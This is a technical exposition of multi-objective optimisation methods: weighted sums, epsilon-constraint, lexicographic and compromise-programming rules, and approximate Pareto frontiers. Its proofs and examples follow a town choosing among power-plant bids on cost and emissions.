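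*Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) compares ways of choosing the weights. For p objectives, an even grid of step 1/d has C(d + p − 1, p − 1) weight combinations, where C is the binomial coefficient. A step of 0.1 gives 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

Random weights avoid a fixed grid, but there is no clear point at which to stop drawing them. Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way to spread random draws, is unsuitable in its usual form. For two objectives, the analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, draws one number from each, shuffles and pairs them, and rescales each pair to add up to 1. A weight is near 0 only when a very small number is paired with a much larger one, so most weights end up near 0.5. Williams and Cai instead pair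 the interval nearest 0 with the one nearest 1, the second nearest 0 with the second nearest 1, and so on. They prove that each weight then stays within its own interval after rescaling.

Williams and Cai also describe an adaptive rule, which subdivides the interval between two weights only if the resulting points are more than a set distance apart. For the town, it would keep subdividing around a weight of 0.6, because B and E are far apart, and would never find C or D between them. The rule needs a second stopping rule, based on how many distinct points the search finds per interval. They leave the computational comparison of these methods to a later paper.

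*Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization*, by Kim and de Weck, also focuses on unexplored regions, but adds constraints that let it reach unsupported points. Das and Dennis later developed normal-boundary intersection, which searches along evenly spaced parallel lines instead of varying weights. In lecture slides for engineers at MIT, de Weck and Willcox describe the points this method finds as remarkably evenly distributed. They add that some may be dominated if the frontier is sufficiently concave, so the analyst has to filter those out.

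With two objectives and a finite list, the analyst can avoid guessing weights altogether. Aneja and Nair's method finds the corners of the hull by using each pair of known points to calculate the next weight:

1. Find the cheapest plant and the cleanest, breaking ties on the other objective. These are A and E.
2. Calculate the price at which they tie. E costs 100 million more and emits 20 kilotonnes less, so the price is 5.
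3. Minimise cost + 5 × emissions. B totals 270 million, against 300 million for A and E, so B is a new corner.
4. Repeat for the pairs A and B (price 1.25) and B and E (price 7.5). Neither gives a lower total, so the search is over.

This takes five optimisations for three corners and, as *Output-sensitive Complexity of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization* (2016) reports, 2k − 1 for k corners in general. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) gives a method for any number of objectives, for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

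Bachtler's proofs show why such a search is complete. The weights that select a given point form a convex set, so for two objectives they form a single interval. If the hull is closed and has a minimiser for every set of weights, the intervals for its corners together cover all the weights. The analyst can then find every supported option by checking only the endpoints of these intervals, collecting all the options that tie there and discarding dominated ones such as G.

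### How well supported points represent the rest

An analyst who uses only weighted sums will miss C and D, but may still find something close to them. Bazgan and colleagues calculate how close. If all scores are positive and the analyst wants a substitute for an option with scores y₁, …, yₚ, the weights 1/y₁, …, 1/yₚ give that option a total of p, so the minimiser's total is at most p. The minimiser's total is the sum of the ratios of its scores to the option's scores. Since these p ratios are positive and sum to at most p, each is less than p and at least one is no greater than 1.

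For two objectives, every efficient option therefore has a supported substitute that is at least as good on one objective and less than twice as bad on the other. For plant C, the weights 1/130 and 1/30 imply a price of 4.3 million euros per kilotonne and select B, which costs 15 per cent less than C and emits 7 per cent more. B is also the substitute for D, with emissions 10 per cent higher than D's.

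With two objectives, no general guarantee better than a factor of 2 is possible. Suppose three options have scores (99, 0.5), (0.5, 99) and (50, 50), to be minimised. The option (50, 50) is unsupported, because at equal weights its total is 100 against 99.5 for the others, and at any other weights one of the others beats it. Choosing either of the others instead gives a score 1.98 times as bad on one objective. Replacing 99 with a larger number M, and 50 with M/2 + 0.5, brings this ratio as close to 2 as desired.

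This guarantee does not hold when the objectives are to be maximised. With scores of (100, 0.5), (0.5, 100) and (50, 50), the balanced option is again unsupported, and each of the other two is 100 times worse than it on one objective. Bazgan and colleagues prove that, for p objectives, the supported options can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor on p − 1 of them.

The guarantee is also about ratios, which make sense only if zero has a meaning. B's emissions are 10 per cent above D's when measured from zero, but 33 per cent above when measured from the lowest bid, 20 kilotonnes. Zero is a natural starting point for costs and emissions, but it may not be for a score on a committee's scale.

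To get close to the guarantee for all options at once, the analyst needs a grid of weights spaced by a constant ratio. If each score can vary by a factor of 10 and the analyst accepts a factor of 2.1 instead of 2, the algorithm of Bazgan and colleagues uses 95 sets of weights for two objectives. For three objectives and a factor of 3.1, it uses about 15,000. The grid has to depend on the range of scores. *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) proves that no finite set of weights fixed in advance can guarantee any given factor for every problem. The same is true of any other finite set of scalarising functions.

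### The case for weighted sums

The main practical advantage of the method, as Bazgan and colleagues note, is that it leaves the feasible set unchanged. For example, the company that links villages by cable can give each cable a single score that combines cost and repair time, then run the ordinary algorithm for the cheapest network on those scores. If it minimised cost subject to a limit on total repair time, that algorithm would not be enough.

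Weighted sums also suit organisations that make many separate decisions. If a ministry applies one price per kilotonne to every plant, the total cost is the lowest possible for the total emissions that result. A ministry that judges each plant by a different standard can usually do better by spending a little more at one plant and a little less at another, as with the nine towns. Weighted sums are also easy to audit, since anyone can check the arithmetic, and Williams and Cai give the demand for explainable methods as a reason for studying them. For this to help, the council has to publish its price, because percentages of "importance" don't show the exchange rate between cost and emissions.

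Some problems that look unsuitable for weighted sums become convex when the options are described differently. Analysts can choose the description freely because weighted sums depend only on the objective vectors. Jiang, Huang and Chen give the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. With a penalty for departing from a reference policy, the objectives are generally not convex as functions of the policy. They are convex as functions of how often the policy leads to each combination of situation and action, so weighted sums can reach the whole frontier.

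In other problems the loss may be small enough to accept. According to *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019), which studies the cost and reliability of ceramic components, the method is usually well suited to a rough approximation of the frontier. The paper also cautions that Geoffrion's guarantee requires a global minimum. The gradient descent used for such components may stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the total but a larger one might, and that point may not be efficient.

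*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) compares methods for designing a beam fixed at one end, where the designer wants to use little material but keep the beam stiff. Each method produced 20 designs. The weighted sum spaced its designs least evenly, partly because the search got caught on locally efficient designs. The paper also measures the area of the plot that each set of designs dominates, up to a fixed corner. The weighted sum scored 0.4629, two methods that limit one objective scored 0.4644 and 0.4652, and the best method, which searches along parallel lines, scored 0.4681. The weighted sum's area was only about 1 per cent smaller than the best method's, but it left gaps in which a designer would have had no beams to choose from.

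## Limits on all objectives but one, and computing the frontier

A weighted sum never selects plant C or D, whatever the price of emissions, but a limit on emissions can select either of them. In the *epsilon-constraint method*, the analyst minimises one objective and sets an upper limit on each of the others:

minimise fₖ(x) over the feasible options x with fⱼ(x) ≤ εⱼ for every j other than k.

The method, which Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer introduced in 1971, is named after the limits εⱼ (epsilon). If the town minimises cost and limits emissions to 30 kilotonnes a year, C, D and E qualify and C is the cheapest. If the limit is 29, the town chooses D. The council can also minimise emissions and limit cost. With a budget of 130 million euros, the cleanest plant it can afford is again C.

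### Which options the method finds

Three theorems, which Miettinen proves in this form, describe the answers.

**Theorem 1.** Every optimum x* of the problem is weakly efficient. If some option were better than x* on every objective, it would meet every limit that x* meets and have a lower fₖ, so x* would not be an optimum.

**Theorem 2.** If the optimum is unique, it is efficient. An option that dominated x* would meet the limits and have an fₖ no higher than that of x*, so x* would not be the only optimum.

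**Theorem 3.** An option x* is efficient if and only if, for every k, it minimises fₖ among the options that meet the limits fⱼ(x) ≤ fⱼ(x*) for all j ≠ k. If x* does not minimise fₖ for some k, another option within the limits has a lower fₖ and is no worse on the other objectives, so it dominates x*. Conversely, if an option dominates x*, it has a lower fₖ for some k and is no worse on the other objectives, so it meets the limits and x* does not minimise fₖ.

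To test whether C is efficient, the analyst solves two problems, one that minimises cost with emissions limited to 30 kilotonnes and one that minimises emissions with cost limited to 130 million. C is a solution to both, so it is efficient. G is not efficient. No plant that emits at most 44 kilotonnes costs less than G's 100 million, but A costs the same as G and emits less.

None of the proofs uses convexity, so by Theorem 3 an analyst who minimises cost and tries every emissions limit will reach every efficient option, supported or not. The method can miss options that are only weakly efficient. It misses the eighth plant from the earlier example, at 130 million and 32 kilotonnes, because B beats it whenever the council minimises cost and C beats it whenever the council minimises emissions. This matters little, because the plant is dominated.

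### Breaking ties

With an emissions limit of 44, A and G tie at 100 million, and the computer may return G. Theorem 2 does not apply because the optimum is not unique, and Miettinen notes that uniqueness is not always easy to check. Analysts have several ways to deal with this.

The simplest way to ensure that the answer is efficient is a second solve. The analyst fixes the cost at 100 million and minimises emissions, which gives A. With more than two objectives, the second solve holds fₖ at its best value from the first solve, keeps the limits on the other objectives, and minimises their sum. Any option that dominated the answer would also meet these conditions and have a lower sum, so the answer is efficient.

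A single solve is enough if the analyst adds a small reward for staying below the limits. Mavrotas and Florios (2013), in *An improved version of the augmented ε-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*, use this approach. In the town's case, the computer would minimise

cost − δ × (limit − emissions)/20,

where 20 kilotonnes is the range of emissions on the frontier and δ is between a millionth and a thousandth. With a limit of 44 and δ = 0.001, A scores 99.9998 and G scores 100, so A wins.

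Any positive δ guarantees an efficient answer, but if δ were above 25, the reward would outweigh the extra 10 million for B, and the council would get B instead of the cheapest plant, which it asked for. If δ is very small, a solver that stops once its answer is within 0.01 per cent of the best possible value may still return G, because the difference between 99.9998 and 100 is within that tolerance.

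The third way is to accept occasional dominated points and remove them at the end. Brandstetter, Gaar and Sinnl (2026) chose this in *An semidefinite programming-based ε-constraint method for the bi-objective single-row facility layout problem* because their problems are slow to solve, and a second solve would mean solving two for each point.

### What a limit costs

The cost of tightening a limit depends on where the limit already stands. If the council lowers its emissions limit from 32 kilotonnes to 31, the choice moves from B to C and the bill rises by 20 million euros. Lowering it again to 30 adds nothing to the bill. A council that fixes one limit in advance doesn't find out how the bill changes with the limit. Miettinen calls the method ad hoc when the decision-maker uses it this way, because nobody can be sure beforehand which limits will lead to a solution they like.

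In continuous problems, solvers usually report a *multiplier* for each limit, which is the rate at which the best score gets worse as the limit tightens. On the frontier y₁·y₂ = 1, minimising y₁ with y₂ limited to 0.5 gives y₁ = 2 and a multiplier of 4. Tightening the limit by 0.01, to 0.49, therefore raises y₁ by about 0.04, to 2.04. Minimising the weighted sum y₁ + 4y₂, which uses the multiplier as the weight on y₂, selects the same point. Under some regularity conditions, the multipliers are the trade-offs along the frontier. In a convex problem, positive multipliers on all the limits also guarantee that the solution is properly efficient.

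A limit can also be too rigid. B costs 20 million less than C, but a limit of 30 kilotonnes excludes it because it is 2 kilotonnes over. Mavrotas and Florios report that Ehrgott and Ruzika proposed letting options exceed a limit for a penalty. With a penalty of 8 million per kilotonne, B's total is 126 million against C's 130 million, so the council gets B. But the council must then state an exchange rate, which the strict limit had let it avoid.

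### Listing the whole frontier

If the council has no particular limit in mind, the analyst can solve without one first, then keep re-solving, each time setting the limit to the emissions of the plant just found, minus 1.

| Emissions limit (kilotonnes) | Cheapest plant | Cost (million euros) | Emissions (kilotonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 100 | 40 |
| 39 | B | 110 | 32 |
| 31 | C | 130 | 30 |
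| 29 | D | 145 | 29 |
| 28 | E | 200 | 20 |
| 19 | None | – | – |

The loop solves six problems, plus a second solve for each plant to break ties, and returns all five efficient plants. Plant B shows why it misses none. B emits 32 kilotonnes and is the cheapest plant that emits at most 39. Any other plant that emits between 32 and 39 is no cheaper and no cleaner than B, so the next efficient plant must emit less than 32, which means at most 31 because all the figures are whole numbers.

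A bigger step can skip plants. With a step of 2, the limit after C is 28, so the loop goes to E and misses D. Kager and Thielen (2026), in *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation*, prove that the loop finds every point on a finite frontier if the step is no larger than the smallest gap between two nondominated points on the limited objective. If the step is larger, each missed point is less than one step better on that objective than some returned point, and worse on the other objective. Here, D is 1 kilotonne cleaner than C but costs 15 million euros more. Kager and Thielen also bound the area of the plot that the returned points fail to dominate. For a step of 2, their bound is 2 × 100 = 200 (in million euros times kilotonnes), while the area lost by missing D is 55.

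On a continuous frontier no step is small enough to find every point, and evenly spaced limits can give unevenly spaced points. Take y₁·y₂ = 1 again, with five limits on y₂ evenly spaced from 3 down to 0.33. The first three gaps between the points are 0.7 to 0.8 units long, and the last is 2.1, because a small cut in y₂ there requires a big increase in y₁.

The loop solves few problems, but each can be much harder than the original. Finding the cheapest cable network between villages is easy. Adding a limit on total repair time makes it NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. Brandstetter and colleagues studied a problem that is hard even without a limit, arranging machines or rooms along a line to minimise two weighted sums of distances. They tested 145 cases with up to 20 rooms. Their basic version of the loop found the complete frontier in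 48 per cent of the cases, and their best version in 96 per cent. One improvement was to reuse parts of the previous search. Tightening the limit on one sum only removes layouts, so a lower bound on the other sum for a group of layouts remains valid.

### Three or more objectives

With two objectives, the next efficient plant must be cleaner than the last. If the council adds noise as a third objective, the next plant may be cleaner or quieter, so the analyst can't tighten only one limit.

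The analyst can set the limits on a grid. Dividing the range of each limited objective into ten intervals gives 11 grid points when the problem has two objectives, 121 when it has three and 14,641 when it has five. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), on scheduling power stations, notes that choosing suitable limits gets harder as objectives are added. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, some limits leave no feasible design and others exclude no designs.

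The four options that made the payoff table misleading also show how wasteful a grid can be. Their scores are (0, 4, 4), (4, 0, 4), (4, 4, 0) and (6, 1, 1). Suppose the analyst minimises the first objective and tries every whole-number limit from 0 to 4 on the other two. The analyst then has to solve 25 problems to find four points. Seven of the problems have no solution, although every limit is within the range of its objective, and the other 18 return the same four points repeatedly.

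The lecture slides *Multiobjective Optimization* describe a better approach, which Klamroth and colleagues published in 2015. The analyst keeps a list of *search zones*, each with its own limits, that together cover everywhere an undiscovered point could be:

1. Without limits, the optimum is (0, 4, 4). Any other efficient option must score at most 3 on the second objective or at most 3 on the third, which gives two zones.
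2. The optimum in the first zone is (4, 0, 4), and in the second it is (4, 4, 0). Whatever remains in either zone must score at most 3 on both objectives.
3. The optimum in that smaller zone is (6, 1, 1). Anything left must score 0 on one of the two objectives and at most 3 on the other.
4. Neither of those last two zones contains an option, so the search is over.

This requires solving six problems instead of 25. Mavrotas and Florios keep the grid but skip the points that would repeat an answer. If an option clears a limit by 20 units and the grid step is 8, solving with the next two tighter limits would give the same option.

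The amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of objectives. Mavrotas and Florios report that an earlier adaptive scheme by Laumanns and colleagues solves on the order of kᵖ⁻¹ problems, where k is the number of nondominated points and p the number of objectives. For 100 points, that is on the order of 100 problems if there are two objectives and 10,000 if there are three. They also cite a different exact algorithm, by Lokman, which took 51 hours to list the 27,260 efficient solutions of one problem with three objectives and 200 items to choose from.

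### Strict priorities

A council that does not want to set limits may instead rank its objectives. The analyst then minimises them in order of priority, using each later objective only to break ties on the earlier ones. This is called *lexicographic optimisation* because dictionaries order words in the same way, by first letter and then by second letter among words that begin alike.

If cost comes first, A and G tie at 100 million and the council gets A, which is cleaner. If emissions come first, it gets E. Neither order gives B, C or D. The chosen option is always efficient, because any option that dominated it would be better on the first objective where the two differ and so would have ranked higher. With p objectives there are p! orders of priority, so the rule can give at most p! answers, or 6 for three objectives.

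The weakness is that the second objective counts only when options tie on the first. If G's bidder lowered the price by one euro, a council that put cost first would choose G and emit another 4 kilotonnes a year to save that euro. Measuring cost more precisely makes ties rarer, so emissions affect the choice less often. Strict priorities work better where ties are common. For example, many schedules cover every flight, so an airline could first minimise the number of flights without a crew and then minimise cost.

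The council could also treat nearly equal costs as ties. If it accepts any plant within 10 million of the cheapest and picks the cleanest of these, it gets B. This is the epsilon-constraint method with a cost limit of 110 million, except that the limit depends on the cheapest bid. A new bid of 95 million for a plant that emits 50 kilotonnes would lower the limit to 105 million, so the council would switch from B to A.

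In a linear problem, some set of positive weights gives the same answer as any given order of priority. On the disc of radius 1 no positive weights do, because giving the first objective priority leads to the improperly efficient point (0, 1). (The lexicographic worst-first rule also compares scores one at a time, but it starts with each option's worst score and doesn't rank the objectives.)

### Frontiers too long to list

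A frontier can be too long for any algorithm to list. *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* (Perny and Spanjaard, 2012) describes an example that Hansen published in 1980. A driver follows a route of n stages, numbered from 0 to n − 1. At stage i the driver can take a toll road that costs 2ⁱ euros and causes no delay, or a free road that causes a delay of 2ⁱ minutes.

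With three stages, the tolls are 1, 2 and 4 euros. The eight routes cost 0, 1, 2, …, 7 euros in total, and the delay in minutes is always 7 minus the total toll, so a cheaper route is always slower and all eight are nondominated. With n stages, all 2ⁿ routes are nondominated for the same reason. No two have the same total toll, because every whole number has only one binary representation, and the toll and the delay always add up to 2ⁿ − 1.

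All 2ⁿ routes are therefore on the frontier. With 20 stages there are about a million, and with 50 about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to list at a million a second. Weighted sums don't solve the problem, because every route minimises the sum of toll and delay.

The frontier can grow exponentially with problem size in many other problems. *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023), which weighs the cost of cables against the cost of digging trenches for them, adapts Hansen's construction to get 2 to the power n/2 nondominated points from a problem of size n. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020), the number of efficient solutions is exponential in the worst case for virtually every multi-objective problem.

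These worst cases need extreme numbers. In Hansen's example with 50 stages, the last toll is about 560 trillion euros. If every toll were a whole number of euros between 0 and 100, the total toll could take at most 5,001 values. The frontier would then have at most 5,001 points, because two nondominated points can't have the same total toll.

### Approximate frontiers

When the frontier is very long, an analyst can look for a short list of points that comes close to all of it. One objective vector *approximately dominates* another, with tolerance e, if each of its scores is at most 1 + e times the other's. An *approximate frontier* is a set of feasible points that includes, for each point on the frontier, at least one that approximately dominates it.

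For the town and a tolerance of 10 per cent, B, C and E are enough, and no two plants would be enough. B costs 10 per cent more than A but is cleaner, and C emits about 3 per cent more than D but is cheaper.

Approximate dominance is not transitive, so deleting options one at a time can leave no option close to one that was deleted. C approximately dominates D, and B approximately dominates C because B's emissions are only about 7 per cent higher. But B emits 10.3 per cent more than D, so a council that deleted D because of C, and then C because of B, would have no option left within 10 per cent of D.

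A short approximate frontier always exists. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000), prove this for any problem with a fixed number of objectives whose positive scores a computer can calculate in polynomial time. For two objectives, each ranging from 1 to a million, and e = 0.1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Divide the range of the first objective into bands whose upper end is 1.1 times their lower end: 1 to 1.1, 1.1 to 1.21, and so on. Since ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1) is about 144.95, this takes 145 bands.
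2. In each band that contains any feasible points, keep one with the lowest second score.
3. Any other point in the band has a second score at least as high, and a first score at least 1/1.1 times that of the point kept. The point kept therefore approximately dominates it.

With e = 0.1, at most 145 points are enough, however many points the frontier has. With e = 0.01, the number is about 1,390. The method also handles Hansen's 50-stage example. If we add 1 to both scores to avoid zeros, each ranges from 1 to 2⁵⁰, and 364 points represent all of the roughly 10¹⁵ routes when e = 0.1.

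These sets are approximate on the first objective and exact on the second. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) studies sets of this kind. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis divide every objective into bands and keep one point in each occupied box, which gives a looser bound on the number of points. With p objectives, the analyst can divide all but one into bands, which gives at most 145ᵖ⁻¹ points. That is 21,025 points for three objectives but about 442 million for five, so the guarantee has little practical use when there are many objectives.

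The theorem shows that a short list exists, but not how to find it without listing every option first. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that a computer can construct an approximate frontier in time polynomial in the problem's size and in 1/e if and only if it can solve an easier problem in such time. Given a target for each objective, it must either return an option that meets all the targets or correctly report that no option beats every target by a factor of 1 + e. If some option meets all the targets but none beats them all by that factor, either answer is acceptable.

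This leeway makes some hard problems easy. Suppose the driver has 50 stages with arbitrary tolls and delays, a budget of b euros for tolls, and a target for the delay. Finding the exact fastest route within the budget is NP-hard. But the computer can round each toll up to a multiple of b/550 and work through the stages in order, recording the smallest delay for each possible total of rounded tolls up to b. There are 551 such totals, so it fills in about 27,500 entries instead of comparing 10¹⁵ routes. Rounding adds at most b/11 to a route's total, so any route that costs at most b/1.1 still fits the budget. Because tolls are only rounded up, every route the computer finds costs at most b.

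In other problems the leeway does not help. For example, a network engineer may want to separate two points by cutting links that each have two kinds of cost. Minimising either cost alone is easy, but Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that no algorithm can construct the approximate frontier in time polynomial in the problem's size and 1/e, unless P = NP.

Bands may also give more points than necessary. The town needs only three plants, but bands of 10 per cent on cost, starting from 100 million, would keep four, namely C, D, E and either A or B. Vassilvitskii and Yannakakis found an algorithm for two objectives that returns at most three times as many points as the smallest possible set, whenever the problem with targets can be solved in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008), in *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems*, reduced the factor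 to two for a broad class of problems, including routes and cable networks, and proved that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard.

An approximate frontier still leaves the decision-maker with a choice, but it also makes a single answer easier to compute. Büsing, Goetzmann and colleagues (2012), in *Reference Point Methods and Approximation in Multicriteria Optimization*, prove that for discrete minimisation problems, the frontier can be approximated efficiently if and only if compromise solutions, the options nearest the ideal point, can also be approximated efficiently.

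## Compromise solutions: the point nearest the ideal

A council that states neither a price nor a limit can still pick one plant if the analyst applies a rule that uses only the scores. The best-known rule picks a *compromise solution*, the option nearest the ideal point. The ideal point combines the best value of each objective, and no plant attains it.

### Measuring the distance

Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, proposed the rule for groups. Yu's "utopia point" is the group's ideal point, where each person has the highest utility that any feasible decision could give them. A person's *regret* is how far a decision falls short of that utility, and the group should choose the decision with the least regret overall. Milan Zeleny developed the same idea in 1973 under the name *compromise programming*. According to Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, Zeleny later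 called closeness to the ideal "the rationale of human choice".

For a single decision-maker with k objectives, the regret rᵢ is the option's score on objective i minus the ideal value. The rule minimises

(w₁r₁ᵖ + w₂r₂ᵖ + … + wₖrₖᵖ)^(1/p),

where the weights wᵢ are positive and the exponent p is at least 1. (Here p no longer stands for the number of objectives.) With p = 1 and equal weights, the distance is the total regret. With p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean. As p grows, the largest regret counts for more and more, and in the limit, p = ∞, the distance is just the largest weighted regret. This is the *Chebyshev distance*.

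On the normalised scale, each plant's regrets are its normalised scores. The table gives the distances with equal weights.

| Plant | Regrets (cost, emissions) | Total regret (p = 1) | Euclidean distance (p = 2) | Worst regret (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.10, 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.58** | 0.50 |
| D | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.64 | **0.45** |
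| E | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B is nearest the ideal for p up to about 1.7, C from there to about 6.2, and D for higher p. The rule can therefore select either of the two plants that no weighted sum selects.

### What the exponent does

With p = 1 and equal weights, the rule is a weighted sum, and a kilotonne of emissions is priced at 5 million euros at every plant. With a higher p, the price depends on the plant. For a small change, one normalised unit of emissions is worth (r₂/r₁)^(p−1) normalised units of cost, where r₁ is the cost regret and r₂ the emissions regret. With p = 2, the price is 30 million euros per kilotonne at B, where the emissions regret is six times the cost regret, 8.3 million at C and 5 million at D. Moving from B to C costs 10 million per kilotonne, which is below the price at B, and the whole move reduces the distance to the ideal. Moving from C to D costs 15 million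 per kilotonne, which is above the price at C, so the Euclidean rule selects C.

As p increases, the chosen plant's total regret rises from 0.70 to 0.80 to 0.90, and its worst regret falls from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.45. Yu interpreted p as balancing the group's welfare against that of its worst-off member. Yu and Leitmann state this pattern of rising total regret and falling worst regret for two objectives, provided that the feasible vectors together with everything they dominate form a convex set. The town's list does not meet this condition, but with two objectives and equal weights the result holds for any set.

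1. The smaller of y's two regrets must be below the smaller of x's, or x would be nearer than y under q.
2. So a move from x to y raises the larger regret and lowers the smaller one. Since y is at least as near under q, the fall in the smaller regret's q-th power is at least as big as the rise in the larger one's.
3. Going from p-th powers to q-th powers magnifies changes in large numbers more than changes in small ones. In p-th powers, the fall must therefore exceed the rise.
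4. Then y is nearer than x under p, which contradicts the choice of x.

So the worst regret never rises with p, and a similar argument shows that the total regret never falls.

Both results fail with three objectives. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, built an example to show that extending them is almost impossible. A list of four options is enough to see the problem. Suppose the normalised scores are

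(0.6, 0.6, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

The total regrets of the four options are 1.2, 1.3, 2 and 2, so p = 1 selects the option with regrets (0.6, 0.6, 0). The Euclidean distances are 0.85, 0.82, 1.41 and 1.41, so p = 2 selects (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which raises the worst regret from 0.6 to 0.7. The Chebyshev distance selects (0.6, 0.6, 0) again, which lowers the total regret from 1.3 to 1.2. With more than two objectives, raising p to protect the worst-off objective may therefore increase the worst regret.

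Yu and Leitmann also consider a control problem for which the engineer M. E. Salukvadze had proposed the Euclidean rule. An object starts at rest one unit to the right of a mark, can accelerate by at most one unit in either direction, and must finish at the mark. It should arrive as soon as possible and be moving to the right as fast as possible when it does. The fastest route takes 1.41 units of time, but the object arrives moving left. The highest possible final speed to the right is 2.45, so the ideal point combines that speed with a time of 1.41.

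| Exponent | Time taken | Final speed to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.54 |
| ∞ | 3.08 | 0.79 |

Other exponents give solutions between these, and Yu and Leitmann see "no special reason" to prefer the Euclidean one. The distances in this example also add time to speed, so measuring time in different units would change all three answers, except by coincidence.

### Which options the rule can return

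For any finite p and positive weights, the option nearest the ideal is efficient. An option that dominated it would have lower regret on at least one objective and no higher regret on any other, so it would be nearer. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl give the same proof for every *strictly monotone* norm, meaning any measure of distance that falls whenever one regret falls and none rises.

The compromise solution is also properly efficient when the feasible vectors form a compact set. Neussel and Stein (2025) prove this in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* by replacing each regret with its p-th power. The rule then minimises a weighted sum of these powers, so Geoffrion's theorem bounds the trade-offs between them. The trade-offs between the original regrets differ from these by at most a fixed factor, provided that no regret can be zero, which they ensure by measuring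 regret from a point slightly better than the ideal on every objective.

Their bound on trade-offs is

(k − 1) × (largest regret ÷ smallest regret)^(p−1) × (largest ratio of two weights),

where the regrets range over all feasible options and objectives. If the analyst measures the town's efficient plants from a point 0.1 normalised units below the ideal, the regrets run from 0.1 to 1.1. With equal weights the bound is 1 for p = 1, 11 for p = 2 and 121 for p = 3. It is generous, since the best trade-off available from C is only 2, but it shows that a higher exponent can tolerate more extreme trade-offs.

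The change of scale also explains why the rule can select unsupported plants. Squaring the regrets moves B, C and E to (0.01, 0.36), (0.09, 0.25) and (1, 0). C was above the straight line from B to E before squaring and is now below it. All five efficient plants are supported on the squared scale, so the Euclidean rule can select any of them with suitable weights.

| Weight on squared emissions regret, per unit of weight on squared cost regret | Nearest plant |
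|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | A |
| 0.016 to 0.73 | B |
| 0.73 to 2.4 | C |
| 2.4 to 3.9 | D |
| Above 3.9 | E |

Neussel and Stein prove that if some positive weights select an option at one exponent, then at any higher exponent other positive weights make it the only answer. The new weight on each objective is the old one divided by a power of the option's regret on that objective, where the power is the difference between the exponents. For the town, some weights select C once p is above about 1.2, and some select D once p is above about 1.6.

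Büsing and colleagues calculate an exponent p high enough that every frontier point is the nearest to the ideal under some choice of weights. They start with a driver who has three routes, with fuel consumption and travel time of (10, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 10). No weighted sum selects the balanced route, (6, 6). Its regrets relative to the ideal point (1, 1) are (5, 5), against (9, 0) and (0, 9) for the other two routes, so with equal weights it is the nearest to the ideal for any p above about 1.18.

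In general, suppose that all scores are whole numbers between 0 and M. Any given frontier point can be made the nearest by weighting each regret by the reciprocal of that point's own regret, before taking powers, and choosing a large enough p. Each of the chosen point's weighted regrets is then 1, so its distance is k^(1/p). Any other point must be worse on some objective by at least one unit, so one of its weighted regrets is at least 1 + 1/M. The chosen point is therefore the nearest when k^(1/p) is below 1 + 1/M, that is, when p is greater than log k / log(1 + 1/M). If the chosen point has a regret of zero, a large enough weight on that objective has the same effect. With the town's scores, which go up to 200, any exponent above 139 is guaranteed to be enough, although 1.6 is enough for these particular plants.

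If the scores are not whole numbers, there may be no single finite exponent whose solutions include every nondominated point. But Neussel and Stein cite a proof that the solutions for all exponents and positive weights together come arbitrarily close to every nondominated point, if the set of feasible score vectors is closed and each score has a lower limit.

Distance rules also have an advantage in convex problems, even though weighted sums can reach every properly efficient option there. On the straight frontier y₁ + y₂ = 1, with neither score negative, the point that minimises a weighted sum jumps from one end to the other as the weights pass equality. Minimising w·y₁² + (1 − w)·y₂² instead gives y₁ = 1 − w, a point that moves smoothly along the whole frontier as w changes.

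### The largest regret alone

Minimising the Chebyshev distance can reach unsupported options without a high exponent. To do this, an analyst minimises a single number α, subject to α being at least as large as each weighted regret. If the original problem is linear, the new problem is too.

**Theorem.** If regrets are measured from a point strictly better than the ideal on every objective, an option is weakly efficient if and only if it minimises the largest weighted regret for some positive weights.

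If some option were better than the minimiser on every objective, its largest weighted regret would be smaller, which is impossible, so the minimiser is weakly efficient. Conversely, suppose an option is weakly efficient, and weight each regret by the reciprocal of that option's own regret, so that all its weighted regrets are 1. An option with a smaller maximum would have every weighted regret below 1 and would therefore be better on every objective, which contradicts weak efficiency. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl prove the theorem this way, without assuming convexity.

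Minimising the largest weighted regret guarantees only a weakly efficient solution, which another option may dominate. Suppose a developer offers the eighth plant described earlier, at 130 million euros and 32 kilotonnes, and the council counts cost regrets double. The weighted regrets are (0.2, 0.6) for B, (0.6, 0.5) for C and (0.6, 0.6) for the eighth plant. All three have a largest regret of 0.6, so the computer may return the eighth plant, which both B and C dominate.

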